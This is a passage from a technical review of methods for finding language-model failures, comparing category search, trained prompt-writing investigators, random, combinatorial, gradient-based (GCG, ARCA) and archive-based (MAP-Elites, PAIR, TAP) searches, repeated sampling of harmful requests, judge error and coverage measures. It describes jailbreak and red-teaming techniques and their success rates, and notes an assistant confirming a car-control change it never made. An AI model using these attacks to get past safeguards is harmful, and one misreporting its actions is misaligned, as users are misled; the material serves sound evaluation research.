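| Llama, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

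Random sampling scored lowest in all 24 combinations of model and principle. Reinforcement learning scored highest in 19 of them and query-category iteration in the other five, though some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Query-category iteration needed far fewer queries to reach high scores, so it is the better choice when the number of queries is limited.

The team turned the filter off for this comparison, which makes it less relevant to ordinary users. On GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, the best category that reinforcement learning found for abuse was requests telling the model to be rude and aggressive. Both algorithms clearly beat random sampling at finding high-scoring categories, but for innocent requests the paper only gives examples and doesn't measure how large this advantage is.

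In one of them, the category was requests in Chinese for a short, casually worded essay about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often responded with memories of a childhood in China, such as a mother cleaning the house for the holiday. This violates the literal wording of the principle about life history. But the user may have wanted a first-person essay, and a human writer could invent a narrator without deceiving anyone. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how strictly the developer reads the principle.

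Another category was requests in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants". The team generated new requests from the category, and a judge model classified about 29% of the responses as presenting migrants as a problem. The team then changed one attribute at a time, for example replacing Russian with Polish or French, or Paris with Rome or Tokyo. They tried five replacements for each of the four attributes, and all 20 lowered the rate.

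The failure therefore depended on a combination of language, topic and format. Rahn and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that such failures come from training a model on separate datasets, which can teach it accidental associations between a kind of request and a kind of answer.

### Models trained to write single prompts

Rahn and colleagues contrast their method with searches that optimise individual prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an *investigator*, a model that takes a desired response or a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to produce it. The training goal combines three quantities:

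$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \beta_1 H - \beta_2 C$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures how likely the target model is to produce the desired response. $H$ is higher when the investigator writes more varied prompts, and $C$ is higher when the prompts are less natural as text. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the importance of variety and naturalness.

Training has three stages:

1. Collect prompts and the target model's responses, and train the investigator to work backwards from response to prompt.
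2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired response, and train it to prefer the ones that make that response more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written.

The penalty is there because some investigators learned mainly to ask the target model to repeat a given text. For a described behaviour, the method first looks for a response that fits the description, then for a prompt that produces it.

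Li and colleagues used this to make Llama-3.1 8B support common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. One prompt was a question about how matadors provoke the bull, and the response included the claim that the cape's colour stimulates it to charge. A real user might ask that question, so prompts from a trained investigator needn't be strange.

With 25 prompts per misconception, the full method succeeded for 85% of misconceptions. A typical prompt may have succeeded much less often. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, 7% would be enough to reach 85% in 25 tries. The target model also served as the judge. An investigator with only the first stage of training already reached 82%.

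Very rare behaviours are harder to train on because almost every prompt gets no reward. Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises. They guide the search with a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses show a behaviour. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that they calculate this bound by sampling from a separate model, which gives a smoother reward.

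Later work by some of the same researchers still searches over single prompts, but groups them afterwards. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models and sorted similar prompts into over 1,300 patterns, which resemble categories. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. The team also sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

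An investigator is useful when a developer wants to know whether any plausible prompt produces a particular behaviour. A category search starts from a broad principle and looks for the kinds of request that lead a model to violate it. Neither approach measures how common those requests are. Schwettmann acknowledges this about her team's methods and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

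### How realistic the categories are

Rahn and colleagues' claim to realism rests mainly on two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSys-Chat-1M, which supplied about 85% of their requests. A bank's customers or a hospital's staff would send a different mix. The team used only the first message of each conversation, so the categories can't describe failures that appear later in a conversation. Li and colleagues also warn that WildChat may include attacks that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards.

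The query generator may also be less reliable on the categories that matter most. It learned from categories with at most four attributes, but query-category iteration uses five and reinforcement learning sometimes uses more than ten. With that many attributes, its requests may differ from the ones real users would send, and the failure rate may differ too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) acknowledges that even forecasts made for large deployments can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts.

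The reward model adds the usual risk of judge error, and the search pushes towards whatever the model scores too highly. Chowdhury and colleagues had this problem with WeirdChat, where an early self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people review what the search found and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

The category's share of traffic is the hardest part of the formula to obtain. The category generator gives the probability that it will write a particular description, but the formula requires the share of requests that fit that description, and one request can fit thousands of descriptions. The team also removed exact duplicates from the chat logs, which discarded information about how often people send common requests.

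A high failure rate is a poor guide to the number of failures unless the category's share of requests is also known. If one request in 10 million fits the Paris category, a failure rate of 29% means about 0.3 failures per 10 million requests. The 0.01% category in the earlier example has a lower failure rate but produces 200 failures over the same number of requests.

A developer with access to real traffic could estimate the share by using a classifier to find requests that fit the category. For the 0.01% category, a sample of a million requests would contain about 100 that fit. But if the classifier also wrongly matched 0.1% of the other requests, it would add about 1,000 false matches, raising the estimated share to 0.11% and the expected number of failures from 200 to 2,200. Having people check a sample of the matches would correct most of this error. The developer could also run the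 confirmed requests on the target model to get a failure rate that doesn't depend on the query generator.

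## Comparison with random and gradient-based search

Finding many failures is impressive only if a simpler search would have found fewer with the same effort. The table compares semantic exploration with typical versions of random and gradient-based search.

| | Random search | Gradient-based search | Semantic exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Black-box | White-box | Black-box |
| What guides the next prompt | Nothing | Derivatives of a score | Judge's verdicts and meaning of earlier prompts |
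| Cost of a step | One response and one verdict | One gradient and up to hundreds of re-scored candidates | One response, one verdict and the work of choosing or writing the prompt |
| Readability of prompts | Same as the source they come from | Often gibberish | Usually good |
| Spread of failures | Common failures appear most often | Usually narrow, around one chosen output | Narrow for local search, wider for archives |

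### Random search

Random search draws every prompt from a fixed distribution, such as a log of user requests or a language model with an unchanging instruction. If the failure rate is $r$, it needs $1/r$ queries on average to find a failure. To see why, call the expected number of queries $E$. The search always uses one query. With probability $1-r$ that query passes, and the search is back where it started:

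$$E = 1 + (1-r)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{1}{r}$$

If one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, random search needs 1,000 queries on average to find one. Half of all searches succeed within 693 queries, but one in twenty needs about 3,000 or more. A search that has found no failure after 1,000 queries still needs another 1,000 on average.

Random search gives a direct estimate of the failure rate. Every prompt comes from the distribution that defines the rate, so the share of failures among the queries equals $r$ on average. A guided search picks prompts that look likely to fail, which raises that share. In the toy pool, a local search that has just finished its first cluster has found 20 failures in about 1,050 queries, or 1.9%, which is 19 times the true rate.

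A tester could correct for this by giving less weight to results from prompts that the search favoured. But the tester would need to know how likely each prompt was to be chosen under both the search and the original distribution. When a language model writes prompts from a changing set of examples, the tester usually can't calculate these probabilities.

Even a random sample needs correcting for the judge's errors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the flagged share of responses as $A = rc + (1-r)f$, where $c$ and $f$ are again the shares of failures and of good responses that the judge flags. Solving for the failure rate gives

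$$r = \frac{A - f}{c - f}$$

Suppose the judge catches every failure and flags 1.099% of responses. The failure rate is 0.1% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, but about 0.2% if it wrongly flags 0.9%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate $f$ therefore doubles the estimate, so $f$ must be measured very precisely when failures are rare.

### Repeated outputs for one prompt

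"Random sampling" can also mean something quite different. Instead of drawing new prompts, a tester can keep one prompt and draw many responses to it. If each response has an independent probability $\rho$ of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ responses is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^N$$

Sampling several outputs for the same prompt shows whether the model can fail on that prompt at all. Using a new prompt for each query gives a better estimate of how often the model fails across a distribution of prompts, because repeated outputs for one prompt all reflect that prompt's peculiarities.

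The two measures can differ widely, as two hypothetical models show. Model A has a 2% chance of failing each time it responds, whatever the prompt. Model B always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. With one response per prompt, both have a failure rate of 2%. With 50 responses per prompt, Model A fails at least once on about 64% of prompts, while Model B still fails on 2%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of this with two Llama 2 chat models. They varied the temperature and other settings that control how random the output is, and drew 49 responses per request for each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success rose as the output became more random. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but for others they raised its probability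 from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) reports how often four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters failed as more responses were sampled per request. The requests were harmful ones, 100 from each of four public test sets. On average, the models failed at least once on 45% of requests with 16 responses per request, 70% with 64, and about 97% with 1,024.

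If every request had the same $\rho$, a 45% chance of failure in 16 responses would imply a 91% chance in 64, well above the observed 70%. The requests must therefore differ widely, with some failing readily and others only once in hundreds of responses. Some of the increase from 45% to 70% may also come from false flags, which accumulate with repeated sampling.

When a harmful request is repeated, most responses are near-identical refusals, which waste queries. Hajra and colleagues reduced this waste by applying the idea behind semantic exploration to the responses. Their method generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses, keeps the 256 that best combine high probability with distance from one another, extends those, and selects again. With 64 finished responses, it reached an average of 96%, about the same as generating all 1,024 in full, in 8% to 29% of the time. The tested version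 measured distance using the target model's internal state, but an embedding from another model could replace it.

### Gradient-based search

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change a single token in a 20-token prompt. Trying them all would take about two million runs of the model for one small improvement. Gradient-based search instead uses derivatives to estimate the effect of every swap at once.

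*AutoPrompt* (2020) used this technique to write prompts that tested what two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned about tasks such as fact retrieval. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar technique to find failures. It searched for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ that together showed an unwanted behaviour, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. A function $\phi(x,o)$ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour.

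The target model must also actually produce $o$ when given $x$. This condition has no useful derivative, because a tiny change in the model's probabilities either leaves the chosen token the same or switches it abruptly. Jones and colleagues replaced the condition with the probability that the model assigns to the output, which changes smoothly. Their search maximises

$$\phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

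where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The substitution works because an output with a probability above 0.5 must consist of tokens that each have a probability above 0.5. Each is then the most likely token at its position, so a model that always picks the most likely token will produce exactly that output.

The search improves one position at a time. Inside the model, each token $v$ has its own list of numbers $e_v$. If $g$ is the derivative of the objective with respect to the numbers at the chosen position, the estimated gain from replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ is

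$$g \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

The search then takes four steps:

1. Compute $g$ with one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the model.
2. Use it to estimate the gain for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Run the model on the best few candidates to get their exact scores.
4. Put the best one into the text, and move to the next position.

Suppose the current token has the numbers $(1, 1)$ and $g = (2, -1)$. The table shows four possible replacements, and the search re-scores the top two.

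| Replacement | Numbers | Estimated gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | (3, 2) | 3 | −0.5 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | Not computed |
| D | (0, 1) | −2 | Not computed |

B has the best estimate, but exact re-scoring shows that it would make the score worse, so the search chooses A. The estimate for B is wrong because it relies on a derivative, which describes only what happens very close to the current token, and B is further away.

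AutoPrompt takes one derivative, at the current token. Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, averages derivatives taken at several random tokens, which they suspect gives a better picture of the whole vocabulary. ARCA also calculates part of the score exactly, because the derivative doesn't show how likely a new output token is to follow the text before it. In searches for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator, ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%. When the search had to find a harmless-looking prompt and a toxic output together, AutoPrompt never succeeded, while ARCA regularly did.

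In one senator search, GPT-2 incorrectly completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models in the study, are far smaller than current ones, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Why gradients need weights and produce strange text

Gradient-based search computes derivatives through every layer of the target model, so it needs the model's weights. To test a closed model, a tester can run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 100 short prompts that had drawn toxic comments from GPT-2, and about 20 of them also drew toxic comments from GPT-3.

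The text is strange because the objective rewards a prompt for its effect and not for making sense. There are far more meaningless token strings than meaningful ones, so the search will usually reach a meaningless one first. One of the French prompts was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which no French speaker would type. A failure on such a prompt may reveal something about the model, but it is weak evidence of what users will experience.

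Such direct optimisation also exploits errors in the judge. When Jones and colleagues included a neural toxicity classifier in the objective, the search found non-toxic text that the classifier wrongly labelled as toxic. They replaced the classifier with a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

To make prompts more readable, they added a term that rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, and kept the opening words fixed. Even without that term, prompts for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, which suggests that better target models lead to better prompts.

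Later work has improved readability further. Hajra and colleagues describe a method called ASETF, which optimises lists of numbers instead of tokens and then translates the result into fluent text. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method that appends an optimised string of tokens to a request. With one response per prompt, ASETF succeeded on 15% of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GCG on 48%. This result covers only one model and test set, but it suggests that fluent attacks still succeed less often. ASETF also needs white-box access.

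### Guided and random search on five applications

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger comparisons of guided and random search. The researchers tested five applications: language models given unsafe requests, two assistants that recommend places to drivers, and two that operate car functions such as windows and seat heating. One assistant of each kind was an industrial system from BMW, where three of the four researchers work. Combining the applications with different language models gave 18 configurations.

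The team described each test by a list of features, for example "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite", and a language model turned the list into a request. Some features made the model add slang or filler words, or leave words out. The guided search, STELLAR, used an evolutionary algorithm to recombine and alter the lists that had led to the worst responses. Two newer versions also rewarded distance from earlier failures and regularly replaced tests that had passed. One of them, STELLAR-DS, chose the candidates furthest from those failures as replacements.

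Random search drew the feature values at random. Combinatorial search tried to cover all combinations of values for any four features, so it was sure to test unusual mixtures, but it did not use the responses. The team ran each method six times per configuration, for two hours each time.

The table shows the average number of failures per run, after removing near-duplicates. The brackets give the share of failure groups that each method reached.

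| Application | Random | Combinatorial | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 77 (65%) | 83 (61%) | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 50 (82%) | 48 (85%) | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 125 (94%) | 122 (94%) | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) |
| Car control, open-source | 25 (54%) | 57 (28%) | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) |

STELLAR found between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many failures as random search. On BMW's car-control system, which the table leaves out, guided search had a significant advantage with only one of three language models. Because it rewards distance, STELLAR-DS found 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR in the four applications in the table. In 4 of the 18 configurations, both newer versions found fewer failures than combinatorial search. The abstract's claim that all the guided versions found substantially more failures in nearly all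 configurations is therefore overstated.

Random search did surprisingly well on variety. Averaged over all five applications, it reached 78% of the failure groups, the same as STELLAR-DS and more than STELLAR's 72%. On unsafe requests, it beat every guided version.

The team calculated these shares by pooling the failures from all methods, grouping them by their embeddings and comparing equally large samples from each method. The shares therefore measure variety per failure, not the total number of groups found. Suppose random search finds 20 failures in 13 groups, and guided search finds 90 failures in 18 groups. A sample of 20 from the guided search might cover only 10 groups, so guided search would look less varied even though it had found more groups overall. A developer with time to read only 20 failures would still learn more from the random ones.

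The measure probably favours STELLAR-DS slightly, because the embedding model that grouped the failures also identified near-duplicates during the search. The groups also don't correspond exactly to failure modes. For one configuration of BMW's car-control system, a company expert inspected the groups and merged related ones, leaving six types of failure. The most common was carrying out only part of a request, and another was confirming a change that the system hadn't made.

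A third type of failure was leaving a light off when the user had asked to "turn" it without saying on or off. Removing near-duplicates may have hidden some failures of this kind, because the similarity threshold was 0.8 and the embeddings of opposite instructions are often more similar than that.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was much more reliable on car control than on the other tasks. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, was 0.96 for car control, 0.79 for unsafe requests and 0.71 for navigation. The guided searches optimised scores from this judge, so they had more opportunity than random search to exploit its errors.

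The paper reports over one million tests, but the total appears to be about half that based on its other figures. In 48 days there is time for 576 two-hour runs, which at 900 tests each come to roughly 520,000 tests. The study is still large, and its six repeats per method give fairly solid support to its main finding that guided search usually finds more failures, but not necessarily more varied ones.

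### Five methods on one map

*Manifold of Failure* compared more kinds of search, including a gradient-based one. It mapped prompts onto a 25-by-25 grid (625 cells) by how indirectly the prompt makes its request and how much authority the speaker claims. Two judge models scored each response from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as failing if its worst score is above 0.5.

The team compared MAP-Elites with random search, PAIR, TAP and the gradient-based method GCG. PAIR has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to the target model's replies. TAP does the same along several branches and drops the weak ones. Each method could use up to 15,000 queries per target model.

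| Method | Llama-3-8B: cells reached | Llama-3-8B: failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: cells reached | GPT-OSS-20B: failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| GCG | 7.2% | 173 | 34.7% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites reached a slightly larger share of cells than PAIR. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached far more cells, but MAP-Elites found twice as many failing ones. None of the methods found a failing cell on GPT-5-Mini. The team could not use GCG on that model because they had only black-box access.

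At least one number in the table's GCG row is wrong, so the whole row is suspect. GCG is listed as reaching 7.2% of the 625 cells on Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, so it can't have found failures in 173.

GCG may also have had a tiny budget in practice. It uses batches of 512 candidates, so if each re-scored candidate counts as a query, 15,000 queries allow about 29 steps. Researchers often run hundreds of steps for a single prompt. Counting a re-scored candidate and a generated response as one query each makes GCG's budget look larger than it was, because re-scoring takes only one pass through the model, while generating a 500-token response takes hundreds of successive passes.

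The comparison also favours MAP-Elites because half of its changes to prompts deliberately move them along one of the map's two axes, whereas the other methods weren't designed to spread out over this map. The experiments don't include a random search that makes the same moves, so it's unclear how much of the coverage comes from the archive and how much from the moves. On Llama-3-8B, random search covered only 33 cells (5.3%) with 15,000 queries, probably more because its prompts came from a narrow source than because of a weakness in random search in general.

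The paper gives no measure of variation between runs for these results, although its settings list three runs per baseline. In a further experiment with 3,000 queries per model, MAP-Elites reached 27.9% of cells on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. Even if the main results varied much less than this, the 1.6-point gap between MAP-Elites and PAIR on Llama-3-8B could be due to chance.

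### Contiguous and fragmented regions

The maps from MAP-Elites look very different for the three models. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells it reached fail, and they form almost one continuous region. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 fail, but they are mixed with cells that pass, so a small change in a request's framing can turn a failure into a pass or the reverse. On GPT-5-Mini, every cell passes.

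*Manifold of Failure* treats the regions as evidence that failures form extended areas instead of isolated points. The fragmented map shows at least that the two axes matter in some places and not in others. The continuous map is weaker evidence than it appears, because a cell counts as a failure if any one of its prompts fails. On Llama-3-8B, the search used about 38 queries per cell it reached. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of failing, wherever it lay on the map, 98% of cells would contain a failure after 38 tries. The map would then look like one large region even though failures didn't cluster at all. The failure rate within each cell would show whether they cluster, but the map records only each cell's worst result.

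GPT-5-Mini's scores are also puzzling. The highest was exactly 0.50 and the average was 0.47, which is high for a model whose responses all count as safe. The final score gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their probabilities. If the probability half used a judge's confidence that a response is safe, confident "safe" verdicts would produce scores just below 0.5. This is only a guess, but GCG's highest score on GPT-OSS-20B was also exactly 0.50.

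### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both studies gave each method an equal budget, but one measured it in hours and the other in queries. Either unit can bias the comparison. Running time depends on how busy a provider's servers are, and Sorokin and colleagues repeated runs that were unusually slow. A query count leaves out the computation used for gradients, judges and the models that write prompts. A fair comparison would include all of this computation, along with any training before the search, and would report the number of calls to the target model separately.

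A fair comparison also requires counting success in the same way for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG sampled one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

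Hajra and colleagues' comparison also has this problem. They conclude that searching over prompts can't replace sampling many responses, partly because GCG succeeded on 48% of requests while their method succeeded on 71%. But they drew only one response to each of GCG's prompts, while their method had 16. Just drawing 16 responses to the original requests succeeded on 49%. GCG's success rate also rose when they drew more responses to its prompts.

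Every elaborate search method should have to beat repeated sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat for each of 160 requests, without changing the wording, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% with about as many tries but a different judge, and most of the other methods were below 60%.

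Using the same judge for every method can still bias a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two target models each fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each. For one model, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of good responses, so the measured failure rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The same can happen with two search methods. Nonsensical prompts may draw confused responses that judges mistake for harmful ones, which would inflate the measured success of gradient-based search. A study should therefore compare the judge's labels with human labels separately for each method.

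A success rate measures model failures only if the requests are harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. In the category for political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one request in ten that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such requests, including the 83% for repeated sampling, therefore partly reflects the choice of requests.

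Near-copies shouldn't count as separate failures. A study should apply the same rule for removing duplicates to both methods, preferably based on an embedding that neither used in its search. It should report both the total number of distinct failures and the variety in samples of equal size, because these measure different things. It should also repeat the runs to test whether any gap between the methods is larger than chance would produce.

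### Choosing a method

Random search is the best choice when a developer needs to know how often a model fails, or when failures are so common that a guided search can't do much better. Guided search becomes worthwhile as failures get rarer, if they cluster in a way the search can detect.

Combinatorial search suits applications with a modest number of features whose interactions cause failures. On the open-source car-control system, it found more than twice as many failures as random search, though they fell into fewer groups.

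Gradient-based search suits a developer who has the model's weights and is worried about one particular output, such as a private address from the training data. It searches directly for a prompt that produces that output, and it doesn't matter much if the prompt is gibberish. Semantic exploration is better for finding many different failures on readable prompts, and it is often the only guided option for a closed model. Sampling repeated outputs is the natural way to test a fixed list of requests that a model must never get wrong.

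Rewording prompts and sampling repeatedly also work well together. On Qwen3-32B, sampling 64 responses to each harmful request produced at least one failure on 15% of requests, and sampling 1,024 raised this to 56%. After Hajra and colleagues made the same small change to the wording of every request, a single response failed on 64% of requests, and sampling 64 responses produced at least one failure on 99%.

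A developer with 10,000 queries for the toy pool could use the first 4,000 for random search. On average, these would find failures in about 2.8 of the five clusters, and about 135 more queries would find the remaining failures in those clusters. That would leave almost 5,900 queries for trying unfamiliar kinds of prompt and repeating prompts that have passed only once. The developer should calculate the failure rate from the first 4,000 results alone, because including the later ones would overstate it.

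## What coverage of a map of prompts proves

Searches that use a map usually report coverage, the share of the map that they have reached. High coverage does not mean that few failures remain. In the earlier map of the toy pool, the only failures are in five of the 100 cells, each with 20 failures among 1,000 prompts. A search that tests one random prompt per cell reaches 100% coverage after 100 queries. In each of those five cells, its one test has a 98% chance of passing, so the search has a 90% chance of finding no failures at all.

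### Visited, failing and bounded cells

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, separate three kinds of coverage:

- *Visitation coverage* is the share of cells where the search has tested at least one case.
- *Exploit coverage* is the share of cells where it has found a failure.
- *Robustness coverage* is the share of cells with a valid upper limit on the severity of every case in the cell, tested or not.

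They studied process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of only the final answer. They searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. The map had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes.

One failing prompt shows that a cell contains a failure, but passing tests can't show that it contains none, because a cell holds far more prompts than anyone can test. If the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts were spread evenly over the 625 cells in *Manifold of Failure*, each cell would hold more than $10^{97}$ of them.

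In Shihab and Afrin's tests on one reward model, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, while random edits found them in 12 with the same number of evaluations. So at least two of the cells where MAP-Elites found nothing contained an exploit.

A cell can also appear free of failures because the judge missed them. In a further test, *Manifold of Failure* replaced its judges with a toxicity classifier that reliably detects only about half of the paper's ten kinds of harm. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites still reached 62.1% of cells, down from 63.0%, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288. In a more extreme case, Shihab and Afrin's program couldn't read one reward model's scores and returned zero every time, which would have looked like perfect robustness if they hadn't noticed and excluded the result.

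Exploit coverage doesn't measure severity either. On another reward model, Shihab and Afrin found exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest raised the score by only 0.005. Counting only increases above 0.01 would reduce that model's exploit coverage from 100% to zero. On the model with exploits in 10 cells, the largest raised the score by 0.294.

Finally, failures may depend on something that isn't on the map. The two axes in *Manifold of Failure* don't include language, for example, so a search in English could fill every cell and miss a model's failures in Russian. MAP-Elites reached 72.3% of cells on GPT-5-Mini and found no failures. That result applies only to the prompts it tried, as scored by two judges, and doesn't show that 72.3% of the map is safe.

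### Other measures of coverage

Some measures use distance instead of cells. Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, worked on chatbots that look up documents before answering. They split the documents into $n$ passages $d_i$, embed these together with the test questions $q_j$, and measure how close each passage is to its nearest question:

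$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j}\, \mathrm{dist}(d_i, q_j)$$

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Because $C$ is based on an average, it can hide a large gap. If 99 passages are at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest question and one is at 0.9, $C$ is 0.892, the same as if every passage were at 0.108.

Broestl and colleagues also propose a version that averages within clusters of passages and then weights each cluster by its size. This always equals $C$, because weighting the cluster averages by size gives the overall average. A third version counts a cluster as covered only if a question lies within a set distance of its centre. They found useful thresholds from 0.15 to 0.8, so the number of clusters covered depends heavily on this choice. They present their scores as a way to compare two test sets, not as an absolute measure.

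*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a prompt's stated requirements that a set of tests exercises. The tests check programs that language models write, not the models' own answers. One prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, converts the rounded result to binary and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. Suppose the program leaves out the last requirement. Tests with the inputs (1, 5) and (7, 13) run every line and pass, so code coverage is 100%. Only a test where $n$ is greater than $m$, such as (7, 5), reveals the fault, and prompt coverage is meant to show that this test is missing.

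To decide whether a test covers a requirement, Tambon and colleagues make a language model pay more attention to that requirement. If this makes the test seem sufficiently more likely to the model, the requirement counts as covered. They then had GPT-4.1-nano write additional tests for faulty programs, guided by either measure:

| Set of programming tasks | Faults found with code coverage | Faults found with prompt coverage |
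|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 16 of 88 (18.2%) | 43 of 88 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 16 of 68 (23.5%) | 39 of 68 (57.4%) |

Some of this advantage may not come from the coverage measure. With code coverage, GPT-4.1-nano saw the faulty program, and on HumanEval+ its tests triggered 61% of the faults but detected only 18%. It had probably copied many of its expected answers from the faulty code. Still, the example shows why a tester should check coverage of what a system is supposed to do. A tester could also measure coverage of a list of principles for a chatbot, but one test per principle would already give full coverage. In the same way, one test with the inputs (7, 5) covers the −1 requirement but leaves every other such pair untested.

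With white-box access, a tester can measure *neuron coverage*, the share of a model's internal units that at least one test activates above a threshold. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compared three test sets that should have had increasing coverage. With a threshold of 0.25, their coverage of Llama-2 was 95.8%, 96.2% and 96.6%. The order was as expected, but when all the scores are so close to 100%, it is hard to distinguish a good test set from a poor one.

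| Measure | Meaning of full coverage | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cells visited | Every cell has a test | Other prompts in the same cell |
| Clusters reached | Every cluster has a test near its centre | Prompts near a cluster's edge or outside all clusters |
| Average distance to nearest test | Every item coincides with a test | At high but not full coverage, a few items far from any test |
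| Requirements exercised | Every stated requirement has a test | Other cases of a requirement, and requirements nobody stated |
| Neurons activated | Every unit has been active | Unusual combinations of units |

### What the covered share can bound

Shihab and Afrin also worked out what follows if a tester does have valid upper limits for some cells. Their results apply to prompts as well as reward models, because the proofs use only a division into cells and a severity for each cell. For a language model, a cell's severity is the score, from 0 to 1, of the worst response to any prompt in it.

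Suppose a share $\rho$ of the cells have a proven severity of at most $\varepsilon$, and no other cell exceeds $U$. Then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

and at most a share $1-\rho$ of the cells can be worse than $\varepsilon$. For example, if 90 of 100 cells have a limit of 0.1 and nothing is known about the other ten, $U$ is 1. The average severity is then at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, and at most 10% of cells are worse than 0.1.

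This average gives every cell equal weight, but users' requests aren't spread evenly across cells. If 60% of requests fall in the ten unbounded cells, the weighted limit is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.64$. Retraining the model to fix failures in one cell can also increase failures in others, so Shihab and Afrin add the largest such increase to $U$.

The share of cells covered doesn't limit how severe the worst cell can be. Suppose a map has 100 cells and a tester has proved that 99 of them have a severity of 0. Coverage is 99% whether the last cell has a severity of 0 or 1, so the worst severity can't be calculated from coverage alone. The same argument works for any share below 100%, because the uncovered cells could include a severe one.

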